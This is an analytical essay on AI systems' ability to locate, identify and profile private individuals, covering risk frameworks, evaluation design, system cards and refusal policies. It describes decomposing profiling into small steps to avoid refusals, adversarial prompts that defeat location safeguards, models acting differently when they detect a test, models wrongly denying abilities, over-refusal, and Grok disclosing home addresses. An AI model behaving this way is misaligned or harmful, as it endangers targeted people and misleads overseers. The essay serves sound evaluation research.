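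xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is an example of what the lower tier can look like. xAI applies "heightened safeguards" to requests that risk large-scale violence, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Its models are supposed to decline other requests under a "basic refusal policy" if they show clear intent to commit a crime that could severely harm others. A man who asks for a woman's address doesn't have to reveal any intent, and xAI's chatbot Grok has given out the addresses of private individuals.

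### Cheaper than what?

A stalker who knows his victim's name can often buy her address. People-search sites sell records for as little as a few cents, while the AI agents that Lermen and colleagues tested on the open web cost $1 to $4 per attempt. If one of these sites already lists the address, AI saves the stalker a few minutes at most.

SB 53 builds this objection into its definition. It excludes risks from information that the public can already get elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", as long as the other source is not itself a foundation model. A listed address clearly fits the exclusion. It is less clear whether a mosaic fact does, such as Petra's flat being empty on Tuesday evenings. No page states it, but anyone could work it out from two public pages. The US Supreme Court faced a similar question about rap sheets in 1989 and treated the compilation as different from the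 scattered records behind it.

OpenAI's voluntary framework has a test that suits the third premise better. A harm is "net new" if it could not have been caused "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with existing tools, for example those of 2021. Identifying a pseudonymous writer for a few dollars would probably count as net new, because it used to take a skilled investigator hours or days. The Frontier Model Forum also asks whether a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools" such as search engines.

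By these standards, the uplift is uneven:

- Looking up a listed address gains almost nothing.
- Locating a photo gains a lot for an ordinary person and little for an expert.
- Identifying a writer gains the most, since language models found many people in a test where an older method found almost nobody.
- Profiling gains mainly in labour, because an agent can work through a long list unattended.
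- Modelling has no demonstrated gain for an attacker who already has a few correct facts.

All of these are gains in ability, and it is unknown whether they have led to more attacks. In the published stalking cases, most offenders already knew their victims. The evidence supports the third premise well as a claim about what AI can do for some attackers, but poorly as a claim about harm so far.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose each new model cuts the cost of compiling a dossier by a fifth. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original. The Forum calls this "risk creep", and Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can hide rising risk across the industry. A developer would notice the change if it compared every model with the tools of a fixed year, but might never notice it if it used the latest rival as the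 baseline.

### Four operations in one category

Locating a photo takes knowledge of road markings and soil, while imitating a person's answers takes a record of what that person thinks, so the two have little in common technically. Petra would also need separate defences, such as covering a shop sign in a photo to make it harder to locate and having an AI system rewrite her posts to disguise her writing style. An evaluator would therefore learn very little from averaging a model's scores on all four operations.

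However, a risk category only has to help people organize their work, and established categories are just as mixed. Policies routinely group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, although making a nerve agent requires different materials and skills from making a nuclear bomb. OpenAI's voluntary framework does split them, tracking biological and chemical threats while leaving nuclear and radiological ones on a research list.

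The best reason to handle person-targeted operations together is that attackers can combine them. They can use a location to narrow down a name, the name to compile a dossier, and the dossier to write a convincing email. A safeguard that checks each step separately can miss the combined operation. This may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely refused when Chen and colleagues' agent divided the profiling into small steps. A monitor that tracks all the requests about one person is more likely to detect the pattern than four monitors that each check for one operation.

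Some defences also work for more than one operation. A system can decline to give a name or an address when its evidence is weak, which protects people from mistaken identification. Developers can limit what an agent's tools return. In both cases the person at risk isn't in the conversation and can't object, so the system has to account for someone other than its user.

Dual use, meaning that the same ability serves good and bad purposes, makes this category of risk harder to police than weapons, but it doesn't make the category incoherent. The Forum points out that the biological skills behind new drugs can also lower barriers to weapons. But few people need detailed help with pathogens, while very many need to check a landlord, find an old friend or read up on a new colleague. A filter strict enough to stop most stalkers would also stop many of these people.

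Modelling has the weakest case for inclusion in this group. Locating, identifying and profiling each produce a claim about a person that an attacker can act on and researchers can check. Simulations of a specific person were no better than simple averages at predicting what people did with money, and no experiment has tested whether a simulation improves an attack. It still makes sense to include modelling because even wrong inferences about a person's traits can harm them, but the evidence for including it could easily change.

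### Privacy harm, misuse or a loss of anonymity

Someone who accepts all four premises could still put the risk under an existing heading, most obviously privacy. In 2006 the legal scholar Daniel Solove published a taxonomy of privacy that already listed aggregation and identification as separate problems. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a large database of AI risks, has a privacy category for systems that obtain, leak or correctly infer sensitive information. That category does not cover the Missouri shop owner who woke to a stream of abuse after a crowd mistook him for a federal agent, because the identification was wrong and nobody had learned a secret about him.

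Misuse fits the stalker better, because it implies that a person with a harmful purpose is to blame. If the operator's account is true, it doesn't fit the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, because no user had chosen him. The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries whose second edition appeared in February 2026, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Person-targeted harm can fall under all three. A stalker's search is malicious use, an agent's unplanned dossier is a malfunction, and a general loss of anonymity is systemic. The AI may perform the same operation in each case, and the same test may measure it.

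A third option is to treat the risk as a harm to society. Dissidents, whistleblowers and journalists' sources often depend on anonymity, and identifying one of them can silence many others. Readers then lose information without knowing it existed. SB 53 counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so its threshold would not cover this loss. Ziosi and colleagues say that capability thresholds are also poorly suited to fundamental rights, because a model's test results do not show whether people have stopped speaking.

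Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* comes close to this view. The campaign group discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, and warns that break-ins to communication systems could endanger journalists and activists. Its main concern is stolen databases rather than the public traces that a profiling agent reads. But it also argues that AI capabilities themselves can affect privacy, as well as the data that companies collect, which is a step towards testing models for what they can do to a person.

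The societal view probably overstates the present danger to some sources and understates it for others. The best model in Desai and colleagues' tests named none of the reviewers it rated as unfamiliar, so a junior official who has never published anything is fairly safe from that method, but a professor who leaks a document with a long covering note is not. A government that already has a list of suspects and samples of their writing needs less help from AI. Any source may also stay silent out of fear, however accurate the method actually is.

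The right heading depends on who is using it. A data protection regulator can act on a privacy harm, and a company's abuse team can act on misuse. But neither heading by itself requires a developer to find out, before releasing a model, how well it can locate or name a person who doesn't want to be found. This is the strongest argument for a separate class, though it supports giving that class its own tests and staff more than it supports listing it alongside biological weapons.

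## Evaluations: what a test should measure

Before testing a new model for person-targeted capabilities, a developer has to decide what to measure. Four quantities matter, and each needs its own evidence.

| Quantity | Question | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do if nothing holds it back? | Tests with the safeguards off |
| Willingness | What does it do when an ordinary user asks? | The share of requests it refuses |
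| Uplift | How much does it add to existing tools? | A comparison with people who use those tools |
| Misuse | How often does someone use it to harm a target? | Company logs, police files and court records |

A model's capability, its refusal rate and the uplift it provides can move in different directions. A new model might be better than the last one at identifying who wrote a text but refuse more often. A model that gives out a person's address every time adds almost no uplift if a people-search site already lists it. No laboratory test can measure misuse, because that depends on how many people want to find someone and what they do afterwards.

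### How a zero can hide a capability

Cybersecurity tests show how low willingness can hide high capability. Developers usually publish a system card, a report on their tests, with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 includes results on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a short description. Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the flaws on its first try with all safeguards off, and none with the default safeguards on.

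Sonnet 5's score of zero is a good guide to what an ordinary customer will get, but it doesn't mean the model can't find software flaws. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may have a model that succeeds about half the time, and Anthropic needs that figure to decide how strong the safeguards must be.

Tests of person-targeted capabilities can measure whether a model refuses a request rather than whether it could carry it out, with no second figure to reveal the difference. OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini describes studying the models' "ability to identify people in photos", but the scores measure how reliably the models refused to do so. o3 scored 1.00 on straightforward requests. On adversarial requests it scored 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the older o1. A model could score 1.00 whether or not it was able to recognize the faces.

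In tests that count correct answers, refusals can also look like a lack of capability. Suppose a model receives 100 unsigned texts, refuses to discuss 95 of them, and names the right author for three of the other five. It has named 3% of the authors. If it would have done equally well on the texts it refused, it could name 60%. But it may have answered only the easy ones, so a tester has to find out what it would have said about the other 95.

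### Did Opus 4.8 forget how to recognize writers?

In April 2026, Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from unpublished drafts, and a much less prominent writer then repeated her experiment. *Claude knows who you are* (2026) describes how the writer cleared the account's custom instructions, changed the user's name to "Unknown Visitor" and opened a private chat. The model responded that it had no information about the user, but it reliably named the writer from a sample of their prose. Asking a model for information about someone is therefore a poor test of whether it can identify them from their writing.

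Anthropic released the next model in the series, Opus 4.8, in late May. The same writer found that it refused the task much more often and that its guesses were always wrong. Other users had mixed results. One needed four turns of persuasion to get any guess, and the model's first twenty names did not include the right one. Opus 4.7 had answered the same prompt correctly without objecting. However, Opus 4.8 had earlier named the same user correctly from 500 words of a different unpublished post.

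These were informal tests on a few people, and even Opus 4.7 had worked much better for some users than for others, so chance and small differences in prompts may explain part of the change. If the change was real, there are several possible explanations:

| Explanation | A version of Opus 4.8 without safeguards | Multiple choice between possible authors | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trained it not to name authors | Names them about as well as Opus 4.7 | Does well | Little change |
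| General training in caution made it less willing to guess | Still declines often | Does well | Declines more hard questions of all kinds |
| A change in training removed the skill by accident | Does badly | Does badly | Worse only at tasks that relied on the same training |
| The whole model got worse | Does badly | Does badly | Worse at most things |

Multiple choice is useful because it tests whether a model can identify an author separately from whether it will name one. *Truesight* (2026), a proposal for a benchmark of this skill, recommends giving the model a fixed list of authors, or reading off the probability it assigns to each name, so that the tester doesn't have to persuade it to answer. Persuasion is a worse method because a long argument can bias the model's guess towards a particular kind of person. The wrong guesses that users got by persuading Opus 4.8 are therefore weak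 evidence that it had lost the skill.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all the capability tests, so a general decline is unlikely. Some users pointed to a drop on Vending-Bench 2, in which the model runs a simulated retail business. Anthropic attributed the drop to a change in training. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, but found that this also made the model more dishonest. It removed that training for Opus 4.8, which then fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. A change in training can therefore weaken one skill while most others improve, although nothing connects the removed training with recognizing writers.

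The evidence for caution is better. On four tests of factual knowledge without web access, Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers of six models, mainly because it declined when it was unsure. Its number of right answers minus wrong ones was about the same as Opus 4.7's. Anthropic also trains its models not to claim abilities they lack. Users described Opus 4.8 insisting that neither it nor earlier models could identify authors. This might be the result of applying that training too broadly.

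Author identification may also be deliberately suppressed. In Anthropic's surveillance tests, Opus 4.8 was more willing than earlier models to question users' stated reasons for their requests. In one, a simulated user asked for a program to infer people's religion and ideology from their social media activity, first describing its purpose as "predictive threat assessment" and then as marketing. The model replied that the new label did not change what the program did. The training behind this behavior could also have made the model wary of naming writers, whether or not Anthropic intended that.

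Anthropic does not appear to have explained the episode publicly, and the card has no section on recognizing authors. General caution probably explains many of the refusals, but it explains the wrong guesses less well, unless users mostly persuaded the model to guess about texts it really did not recognize.

Any loss of the skill was temporary. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, could identify who wrote about half of the unpublished conference reviews in their test, and that Fable 5.2 did better. If Anthropic deliberately suppressed the skill in Opus 4.8, it later either dropped the policy or failed to make it work against the researchers' prompts. The five models tested on those reviews did not include Opus 4.7 or 4.8 (一水, 2026, *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*). Running both on the same reviews, and counting refusals separately from wrong names, would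 show whether there had been a drop at all.

### Testing without exposing anyone

A tester can't score a guess without knowing the right answer. But nobody should know who a truly anonymous person is, and checking a model's guess could expose them. If a tester ran an agent on Petra's epilepsy forum and then confirmed that it had found her, the test would have linked her name to her diagnosis. Researchers have three main ways to avoid this, and each biases the result.

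| Method | Main advantage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Take accounts whose owners are publicly known and remove the identifying details | Real people and a realistic task | The owners were not trying to hide, so they are easier to find |
| Split one account's history in two and ask the system to match the halves | Thousands of certain answers | The halves resemble each other more than two separate accounts would |
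| Recruit volunteers | Consent, and people can confirm facts about themselves | Small groups that probably leave out those with the most to fear |

Lermen and colleagues used the first two. In their Hacker News tests, a language model removed the identifying details. If that model misses a clue, the task is too easy, and if it deletes a remark that a real pseudonymous user would have left in, the task is too hard.

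Testing whether a system can match accounts by splitting one account in two avoids relying on people who link their profiles. When the researchers split Reddit users' comments by date, they left a year between the halves so that the system couldn't match them by mentions of the same current news. They kept only users active enough to leave sufficient evidence and, in the test on film discussions, only those who had mentioned at least one film in both halves. Both filters make sense for comparing methods, but they exclude many of the people who would be hardest to match. Someone who opens a second account to escape a stalker may also change the subjects they discuss, and splitting an ordinary account doesn't reproduce that change.

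Volunteers are the only people in these tests who have agreed to take part, though their posts may still reveal things about relatives who haven't. *Truesight* proposes recruiting people to write new texts on set topics, so that no model would have seen them in training. But people writing on a set topic are less likely to mention incidental details, such as a broken boiler at work, that can identify them.

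Another solution is for an organization that already knows who wrote its private documents to test a model on them and publish only the totals, as Desai and colleagues did for their largest test. The team had access to the reviews and the reviewers' names because one of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had co-chaired the conference's programme committee in 2020, as 一水 explains. Fable 5.2 was right about 55% of those reviews and about 56% of the 398 that six researchers had donated. The close agreement between the two methods is encouraging, although with only six donors it could be luck. One drawback is that testing a commercial model normally means sending confidential text to the company that runs it.

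Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests probably overstate recall. But they argue that the rate of wrong names should carry over to the real world, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about ordinary accounts than about test accounts.

A system may be well calibrated on people who have a public page and badly calibrated on people who don't, for whom every name it gives is wrong. It may also name the same people repeatedly. One user asked Opus 4.7 for its five best guesses about who wrote each of five blog posts, and all five lists included the same writer, who had written none of them. A model that does this would do well in a test of that writer's friends and badly in a test of strangers. The simplest remedy is to include people who can't be found and count how often the system names someone anyway.

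### What system cards report

Most of the results in OpenAI's o3 card that are relevant to people who might be targeted measure refusals. The models refused requests in two categories of sensitive personal data at least 99% of the time. o3 also declined 92% of adversarial requests for "ungrounded inference", such as guessing from a photo which of two people is more dangerous. The section on identifying people covers faces and unsupported guesses, but not working out where a photo was taken, which users began to try with o3 within days of its release.

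One test in the card, PersonQA, does measure something like a capability. OpenAI uses its questions about publicly available facts about people to study how often models make things up. o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly, up from 47% for o1, but its rate of false claims rose from 16% to 33%. OpenAI treats this as a problem of accuracy for the user. For the people in the questions, it means that the newer model produced more correct information about them and also more false information.

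Anthropic's 2026 system cards regularly include a test for "tracking and surveillance", in which another model plays a user who tries over several turns to get help with something harmful. A grader then judges whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. In June, Sonnet 5 agreed to build a set of categories for profiling people but declined to sort real social media posts into them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model did worse on this test than its predecessor, Opus 5. Desai and colleagues later found that Opus 5.5 was very good at naming reviewers. These last two results concern different tasks, but together they are a reason to measure capability and willingness side by side.

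Surveillance results are hard to track over time. Anthropic substantially revised the test for Sonnet 5, so the new scores aren't comparable with those in earlier cards. Two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have no score on the revised test because the company had withdrawn them after a US government export control directive.

The headline figures are even less informative about targets. Anthropic also tests single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and reports the overall share of harmless responses, which rose from 97.4% for Opus 4.7 to 98.0% for Opus 4.8. Responses about illegal drugs improved by about 10 points, which is enough to explain the whole rise if the 16 areas count equally. With the same weighting, a model could get eight points worse at refusing to help stalkers and the overall figure would fall by only half a point.

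Refusal scores are also less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a general behaviour audit in the company's November card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it had identified the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 had been 36%. cheema complains that the card gives little indication of whether this makes the model behave better or worse. The audit is separate from the surveillance tests, but if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its refusal rate in those tests will overstate how often it refuses real users.

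The main gap is in measuring capability. The system cards for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 have long chapters on coding, web search and reading charts, but no section on recognizing an author from their writing or working out where a photo was taken. Anthropic already knows how to run such tests. It measures biological knowledge partly with a "helpful-only" version of a model, with the safeguards removed, and it used a similar version of Opus 5.5 to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. It could use donated texts and photos to test the same version on these two skills.

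For now, outside researchers provide some of the missing numbers. On the conference reviews, Google's Gemini 4 Argon named 37.7% of the authors and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3%, both well below Fable 5.2. But researchers usually get access to a model when everyone else does, so their results come too late to influence its release. Fable 5.2 is available to all users, and the safeguards that Anthropic highlights in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) are for cybersecurity and biology.

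### A standard for reporting results

A useful report would give recall at a fixed level of precision, because otherwise a system that guesses rarely can't be compared with one that guesses freely. The level chosen also affects the conclusion. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts at 90% precision, a model found 54% of people with high reasoning effort and 55% with low effort, so the extra reasoning looked useless. At 99% precision, the figures were 45% and 36%. A report should include both levels, because a fraudster may accept 90% precision, while an official about to arrest someone ought to want 99%.

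A test should also report the cost per target, and preferably the cost per correct name. Lermen and colleagues' web agent cost $1 to $4 per attempt, which works out to roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name among the Hacker News users and roughly $4 to $15 among the interviewed scientists, whom it identified less often. These figures exclude the cost of a person's time to check the names, which could be more than the cost of the search.

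A test should count wrong identifications separately from cases in which the system gave no name. Two systems can each identify 60 of 100 people correctly, but if one gives no name for the remaining 40 and the other names the wrong person each time, they aren't equally dangerous. The count should include targets who have no public page, and the report should state how many there were.

Evaluations should report results separately for each type of target, because an average can be accurate for almost nobody. Fable 5.2's overall score on the conference reviews, for example, doesn't show the gap between reviewers it had a lot of information about and those it had none about. Photo tests should likewise separate homes from landmarks, as Luo and colleagues' risk levels partly do. Petra would learn more from a result for people with one staff page and a few race times than from any overall score.

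Finally, a report needs a human baseline, in which people try to find the same targets within the same time limit, using a search engine and other ordinary tools. Without one, even an excellent score does not show uplift. Luo and colleagues' online recruits and Chen and colleagues' doctoral students are early examples. *Truesight* would add a conventional program for analysing writing style, to show whether a language model was needed. However, it would test only choices from a list, not the open question "who is this?", so it would measure the skill but not the threat to someone whose pursuer has no list.

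A company could publish all of these figures without revealing how to find anyone. Lermen and colleagues reported their recall, costs and errors but withheld their agent and its exact prompts.

The best baseline would come from a controlled trial in which some participants have the model and others have only ordinary tools. Anthropic already lists such uplift trials among its methods for assessing catastrophic risks. A trial on locating or identifying people could also give some participants facts a former partner would know, such as the target's workplace and her sister's name. This would test whether AI helps former partners less than it helps strangers.

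## Refusals: when a model should decline to help

Even after testing how well a model finds people, a developer still has to decide which requests it should decline, which is difficult because people with opposite intentions can send the same words. Petra's former partner can give a chatbot her name and ask where she lives, and so can a process server, who delivers court papers in person. Someone who asks how a hidden GPS tracker works may want to plant one or fear that someone else already has.

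Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, used language models to extract questions about technology from a decade of posts in a Reddit community about stalking, and to sort them by who seemed to be asking. The models attributed 2,797 questions to victims and 242 to people with abusive intentions. A chatbot that refused all of them would turn away nearly 12 questions from victims for every one from an abuser. The ratio among chatbot users may be different, because abusers have little reason to seek help in a community full of victims, and some who did may have hidden their intentions.

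### Three possible rules

A model could refuse by topic, so that it never gives out home addresses or discusses tracking devices. It could refuse by type of target, protecting private people but answering questions about public figures. Or it could judge each flow of information in its context, as the theory of contextual integrity recommends.

| Request | Rule based on topic | Rule based on type of target | Rule based on context |
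|---|---|---|---|
| The former partner asks for Petra's address | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A process server asks for Petra's address | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |
| A stranger asks for a senator's home address | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| Petra asks how to find a tracker in her car | Refuse | Answer | Answer |

A topic rule is predictable, and users can't talk the model out of it with a story. But it fails Petra when she is the one in danger.

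A rule based on whether the target is a public or private person would let a model help a voter study the senator's record, but it would also let the model give out her home address, which a gunman can use to find her, as the Minnesota attacks show. A private person can also become a public one overnight, as the Missouri shop owner did when strangers decided that he had shot someone.

The context rule gives the best results in the table, but only because the table includes who is asking. In a real chat, the first two requests could be the same message, and even a model with perfect judgement would have to give both users the same answer. The context rule can therefore do better than the others only when the conversation contains the relevant facts.

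### A test of judgement with 1,200 photos

A photo contains some of those facts, such as whether it shows a landmark, a child or a protest. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take them into account. Its 1,200 photos came from public collections, and most show people. For each photo, annotators decided whether a model should tell a stranger the exact location, only the city or country, or nothing useful.

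The annotators first answered six simpler questions, such as whether the photographer seemed to want to show the place, whether a face was visible, and whether the photo contained clues the person sharing it had probably overlooked. Under the guidelines, the default for photos of protests, illegal acts or children was to choose no location. Two annotators labelled the same 200 photos and agreed well on the level of detail (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

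Yang and colleagues then asked 14 models where the photos were taken. They also tested nine of these models with a series of questions that narrowed the location down from the country and, separately, with prompts designed to defeat safeguards. They counted an answer as over-disclosure if it was more precise than the annotators wanted, and as under-disclosure if it was vaguer. The table gives both rates for five of the models, with over-disclosure first.

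| Model | One simple question | Series of questions | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% / 7% | 58% / 3% | 61% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% / 7% | 48% / 6% | 60% / 0% |
| o3 | 39% / 11% | 60% / 0% | 11% / 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% / 23% | 35% / 22% | 57% / 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% / 39% | 18% / 33% | 10% / 42% |

Even the best model, o3, matched the annotators only 49.7% of the time when asked a simple question. Choosing randomly among the three levels would match them 33% of the time, and the results under adversarial prompts imply that always giving an exact location would match them at most 39% of the time.

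GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the annotators about equally often (45% and 49%), but GPT-5 tended to reveal too much and Claude too little. When the annotators wanted no location given, GPT-5 gave one 84% of the time and Claude 20% of the time. Claude's caution made it much less useful for harmless photos, and it placed 10% of all photos within 1 km, compared with 29% for GPT-5. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference, which matters to the people in the photos.

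Low over-disclosure doesn't always reflect good judgement. GPT-4.1-mini over-disclosed less than the larger GPT-4.1 (30% versus 44%), and Yang and colleagues suggest that smaller models hold back more often because they are less confident about the location. If so, this protection would disappear as small models improve.

Some models judged the context better than they acted on it. When Yang and colleagues showed GPT-5 the three levels and a summary of the guidelines, it chose the right level for 65% of photos. Showing it three worked examples that resembled the photo reduced its over-disclosure by 24.9%. So developers could probably improve on these results without teaching a model anything new about places, although a real product would have to find suitable examples for each photo automatically.

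The over-disclosure rates measure how precise an answer is, not whether it is correct. Under adversarial prompts, GPT-4.1 gave an exact location for nearly every photo, but only 28% of its answers were within 1 km of the true location, and the rest could still send someone to the wrong address.

The test also covers people in public more than homes. Only about 30 of the 1,200 photos belong to the categories for private spaces, so it barely covers pictures like the view from Petra's kitchen. The prompts contained nothing about the user, so the test can't measure whether a model adjusts to who is asking. The annotators wanted models to withhold the location of a protest, which protects the protesters from the police, but a journalist checking whether the protest happened would need the location. Reasonable people could disagree with the annotators about many of these photos.

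### What the companies' rules cover

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The *Model Spec* (2025) commits OpenAI to "safeguarding individuals’ privacy in their interactions with AI". That wording clearly covers users, but whether it covers someone who has never used ChatGPT and whose name another person types in is less clear. The same document rules out using OpenAI's models for targeted manipulation, which would cover a fraudster who tailors messages to one victim.

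Two other statements apply more directly to targets. When OpenAI announced an earlier update to its Model Spec, it said the model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb or "violating personal privacy". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes an earlier version, which classed sensitive personal data as restricted content. The model was not allowed to supply such data, but it could translate, summarize or otherwise transform data that the user had supplied.

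That exception is necessary, since otherwise nobody could ask for help with a letter from their own doctor. But it helps Petra's former partner more than it would a stranger, because he already has years of her messages to paste in. A rule against the model supplying personal data would not have stopped the man in the San Francisco lawsuit, who allegedly obtained his false psychological reports by giving ChatGPT his own account of the break-up.

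xAI puts more of the responsibility on the user. According to Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, its terms of service prohibit "violating a person’s privacy". The model card for Grok at the time promised filters for classes of harmful requests, but it did not list stalking, harassment or requests for personal information among them. xAI's basic refusal policy adds little here, since it depends on clear criminal intent.

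Other chatbots' replies give some idea of the rules they follow in practice. In January 2026, Sherman asked four of them for "someone's home address". Anthropic's Claude declined because sharing it would reveal private information without the person's consent. Google's Gemini said it could neither provide nor search for private addresses. OpenAI's ChatGPT warned that an exact address could put someone at risk, and Meta AI declined without giving a reason.

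Rules that block a whole topic to protect privacy would also turn away a process server with a lawful reason to find someone. o3's refusals to name people in photos follow the same kind of rule. But a company has to anticipate each topic it needs to block. In Yang and colleagues' test, o3 still gave an exact location for 35% of the photos whose owners did not seem to want to show the place.

### Grok and 33 private names

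Harrison Dupré's article describes how the technology site Futurism tested xAI's rules in December 2025. Its reporters gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, often adding only the word "address", and Grok refused once.

| What Grok returned | Number of names |
|---|---|
| The person's current home address | 10 |
| A former home address | 7 |
| A correct work address | 4 |
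| Details of other people, often with similar names | 12 |

(These add up to 33 even without the refusal, so at least one name probably counts twice.) Grok often added unrequested information, including phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar requests.

Grok found a current home address for about 30% of the names, and gave out other people's details for more than a third. A stalker might go to one of those people's homes.

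The reporters conceded that most of this information was already in people-search databases. They argued that these sites are crowded and hard to use, while Grok compared their records with social media, workplace websites and school records. The test was informal, and Futurism did not explain how it chose the names, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate for Americans in general.

The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, classes the disclosures as actual harm rather than a risk of harm. On that view, the breach of privacy is itself the harm, even if nobody goes to the address. Futurism also reported that when its reporters asked for plans to stalk a former partner, Grok wrote detailed ones. Those requests did reveal an intention, so a filter could have caught them without subtle judgement about context.

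### Do the other chatbots hold firm?

Sherman's January test is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because he asked for "someone's" address without naming anyone, so the chatbots had nothing to disclose. When he asked where else he might find an address, Gemini and ChatGPT both described the kinds of places that hold them. Gemini immediately named specific people-search sites, while ChatGPT did so only after a further question. Both warned against stalking. Sherman notes that anyone could find the same information with an ordinary search engine, but he argues that easy instructions from a chatbot still reduce the effort.

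Later reports describe failures with real people. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a reporter describes getting his own outdated details from ChatGPT. RBC-Ukraine reports that a graduate student at the University of Washington asked Gemini about a colleague's research and also received the colleague's private phone number. The colleague had given the number when registering for a workshop and had not meant it to be public.

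RBC-Ukraine describes another case, in which Gemini allegedly presented a man's personal number as a company's support line. The only known source was a comment he had posted on a question-and-answer site 11 years earlier. The people who contacted him had asked for customer support, not for him, so no rule about which requests to refuse would have helped. The system might have avoided the error by checking for evidence that the number belonged to a business.

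None of these tests used a list of private names like Futurism's. The tests show that ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes disclose what they declined to disclose in December, but not which chatbot is worst now or whether xAI has fixed Grok.

### When the victim is the one asking

A refusal harms the person refused only if the model would have given them useful help. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori et al., 2026) examines how well chatbots answer people whose partners or former partners use technology to monitor, harass or control them. It tests GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots for survivors of domestic abuse, Ruth and Aimee. The questions came from research interviews, Reddit and Quora.

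None of the four chatbots refused a question, but experts found that 86% of their 268 answers to victims' questions were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way (the paper's introduction gives 81%). They rated 54% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe and 74% of Aimee's. The specialized chatbots did no better overall than the general ones.

Many of the unsafe answers contained advice that would be good for someone with a different problem. If Petra removes spyware from her phone, for example, the person who installed it will notice, and he may become violent or destroy the evidence. The chatbots failed to warn about escalation in 80 cases. In 21 cases, they also recommended virtual private networks, which hide a device's internet address, for problems these would not solve, such as spyware already on the phone.

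Survivors may not be able to spot such faults. Prakash and colleagues asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse to rate the chatbots' answers. For every chatbot, participants were at least "somewhat confident" about following the advice in at least 72% of ratings. They rated the answers that experts considered perfect no higher than the flawed ones, although the comparison included only 22 perfect answers.

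This could be a reason for chatbots to refuse such questions and refer people to a specialist, but refusing would not clearly make victims safer. The researchers knew of only three US clinics that specialize in technology abuse, and a victim whom a chatbot turns away will probably search the web. In samples that Tabassum and colleagues checked, about 17% of web pages and 13% of Reddit threads contained damaging guidance, compared with 20% of the answers from five chatbots. Around two-thirds of the searches also led to at least one page containing a link that several security tools had flagged.

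NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, a website by members of Prakash's team, proposes judging advice by asking, "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" Developers could judge a refusal the same way, by what the user is likely to do next.

### The study behind an October headline

Digital Trends warned in the full headline of Mehrotra's *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* (October 2026) that such prompts could help stalkers spy on victims. The article covers the same four chatbots as Prakash and colleagues' paper and is almost certainly based on it. NYU Tandon's headline, *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors*, is much closer to the paper's main finding.

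Of the paper's 193 questions, 54 seemed to come from abusers who wanted to spy on someone, such as one asking for spyware that worked on a particular phone. All four chatbots helped with some of these questions, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of theirs. But each of those two was given only six such questions, so two-thirds would be four answers. That is worrying for a service meant for victims, but the sample is too small to support a percentage.

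"Manipulative prompts" is also a misleading description, since most of the questions came from forums and the researchers did not craft them to defeat safeguards. The set-up was somewhat deceptive, though probably not on purpose, because the researchers introduced every question to GPT-4o and Claude by saying that the user was a victim of abuse who wanted to stay safe. The models therefore received an abuser's question with a victim's story. This may have made them more likely to help than the question alone would have, and a real abuser could easily tell the same lie. The versions of GPT-4o and Claude date from August 2024 and February 2025, so the news reports of October 2026 described models that were already old.

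### Partners get less protection than strangers

For *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) gave six chatbots 1,600 fictional requests each in December 2025. The requests were for messages in which an abuser justifies his behaviour to the victim, including tracking her, threatening her and sharing intimate images. Chatbots from Google, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek refused fewer than 1% of the requests, while ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of them.

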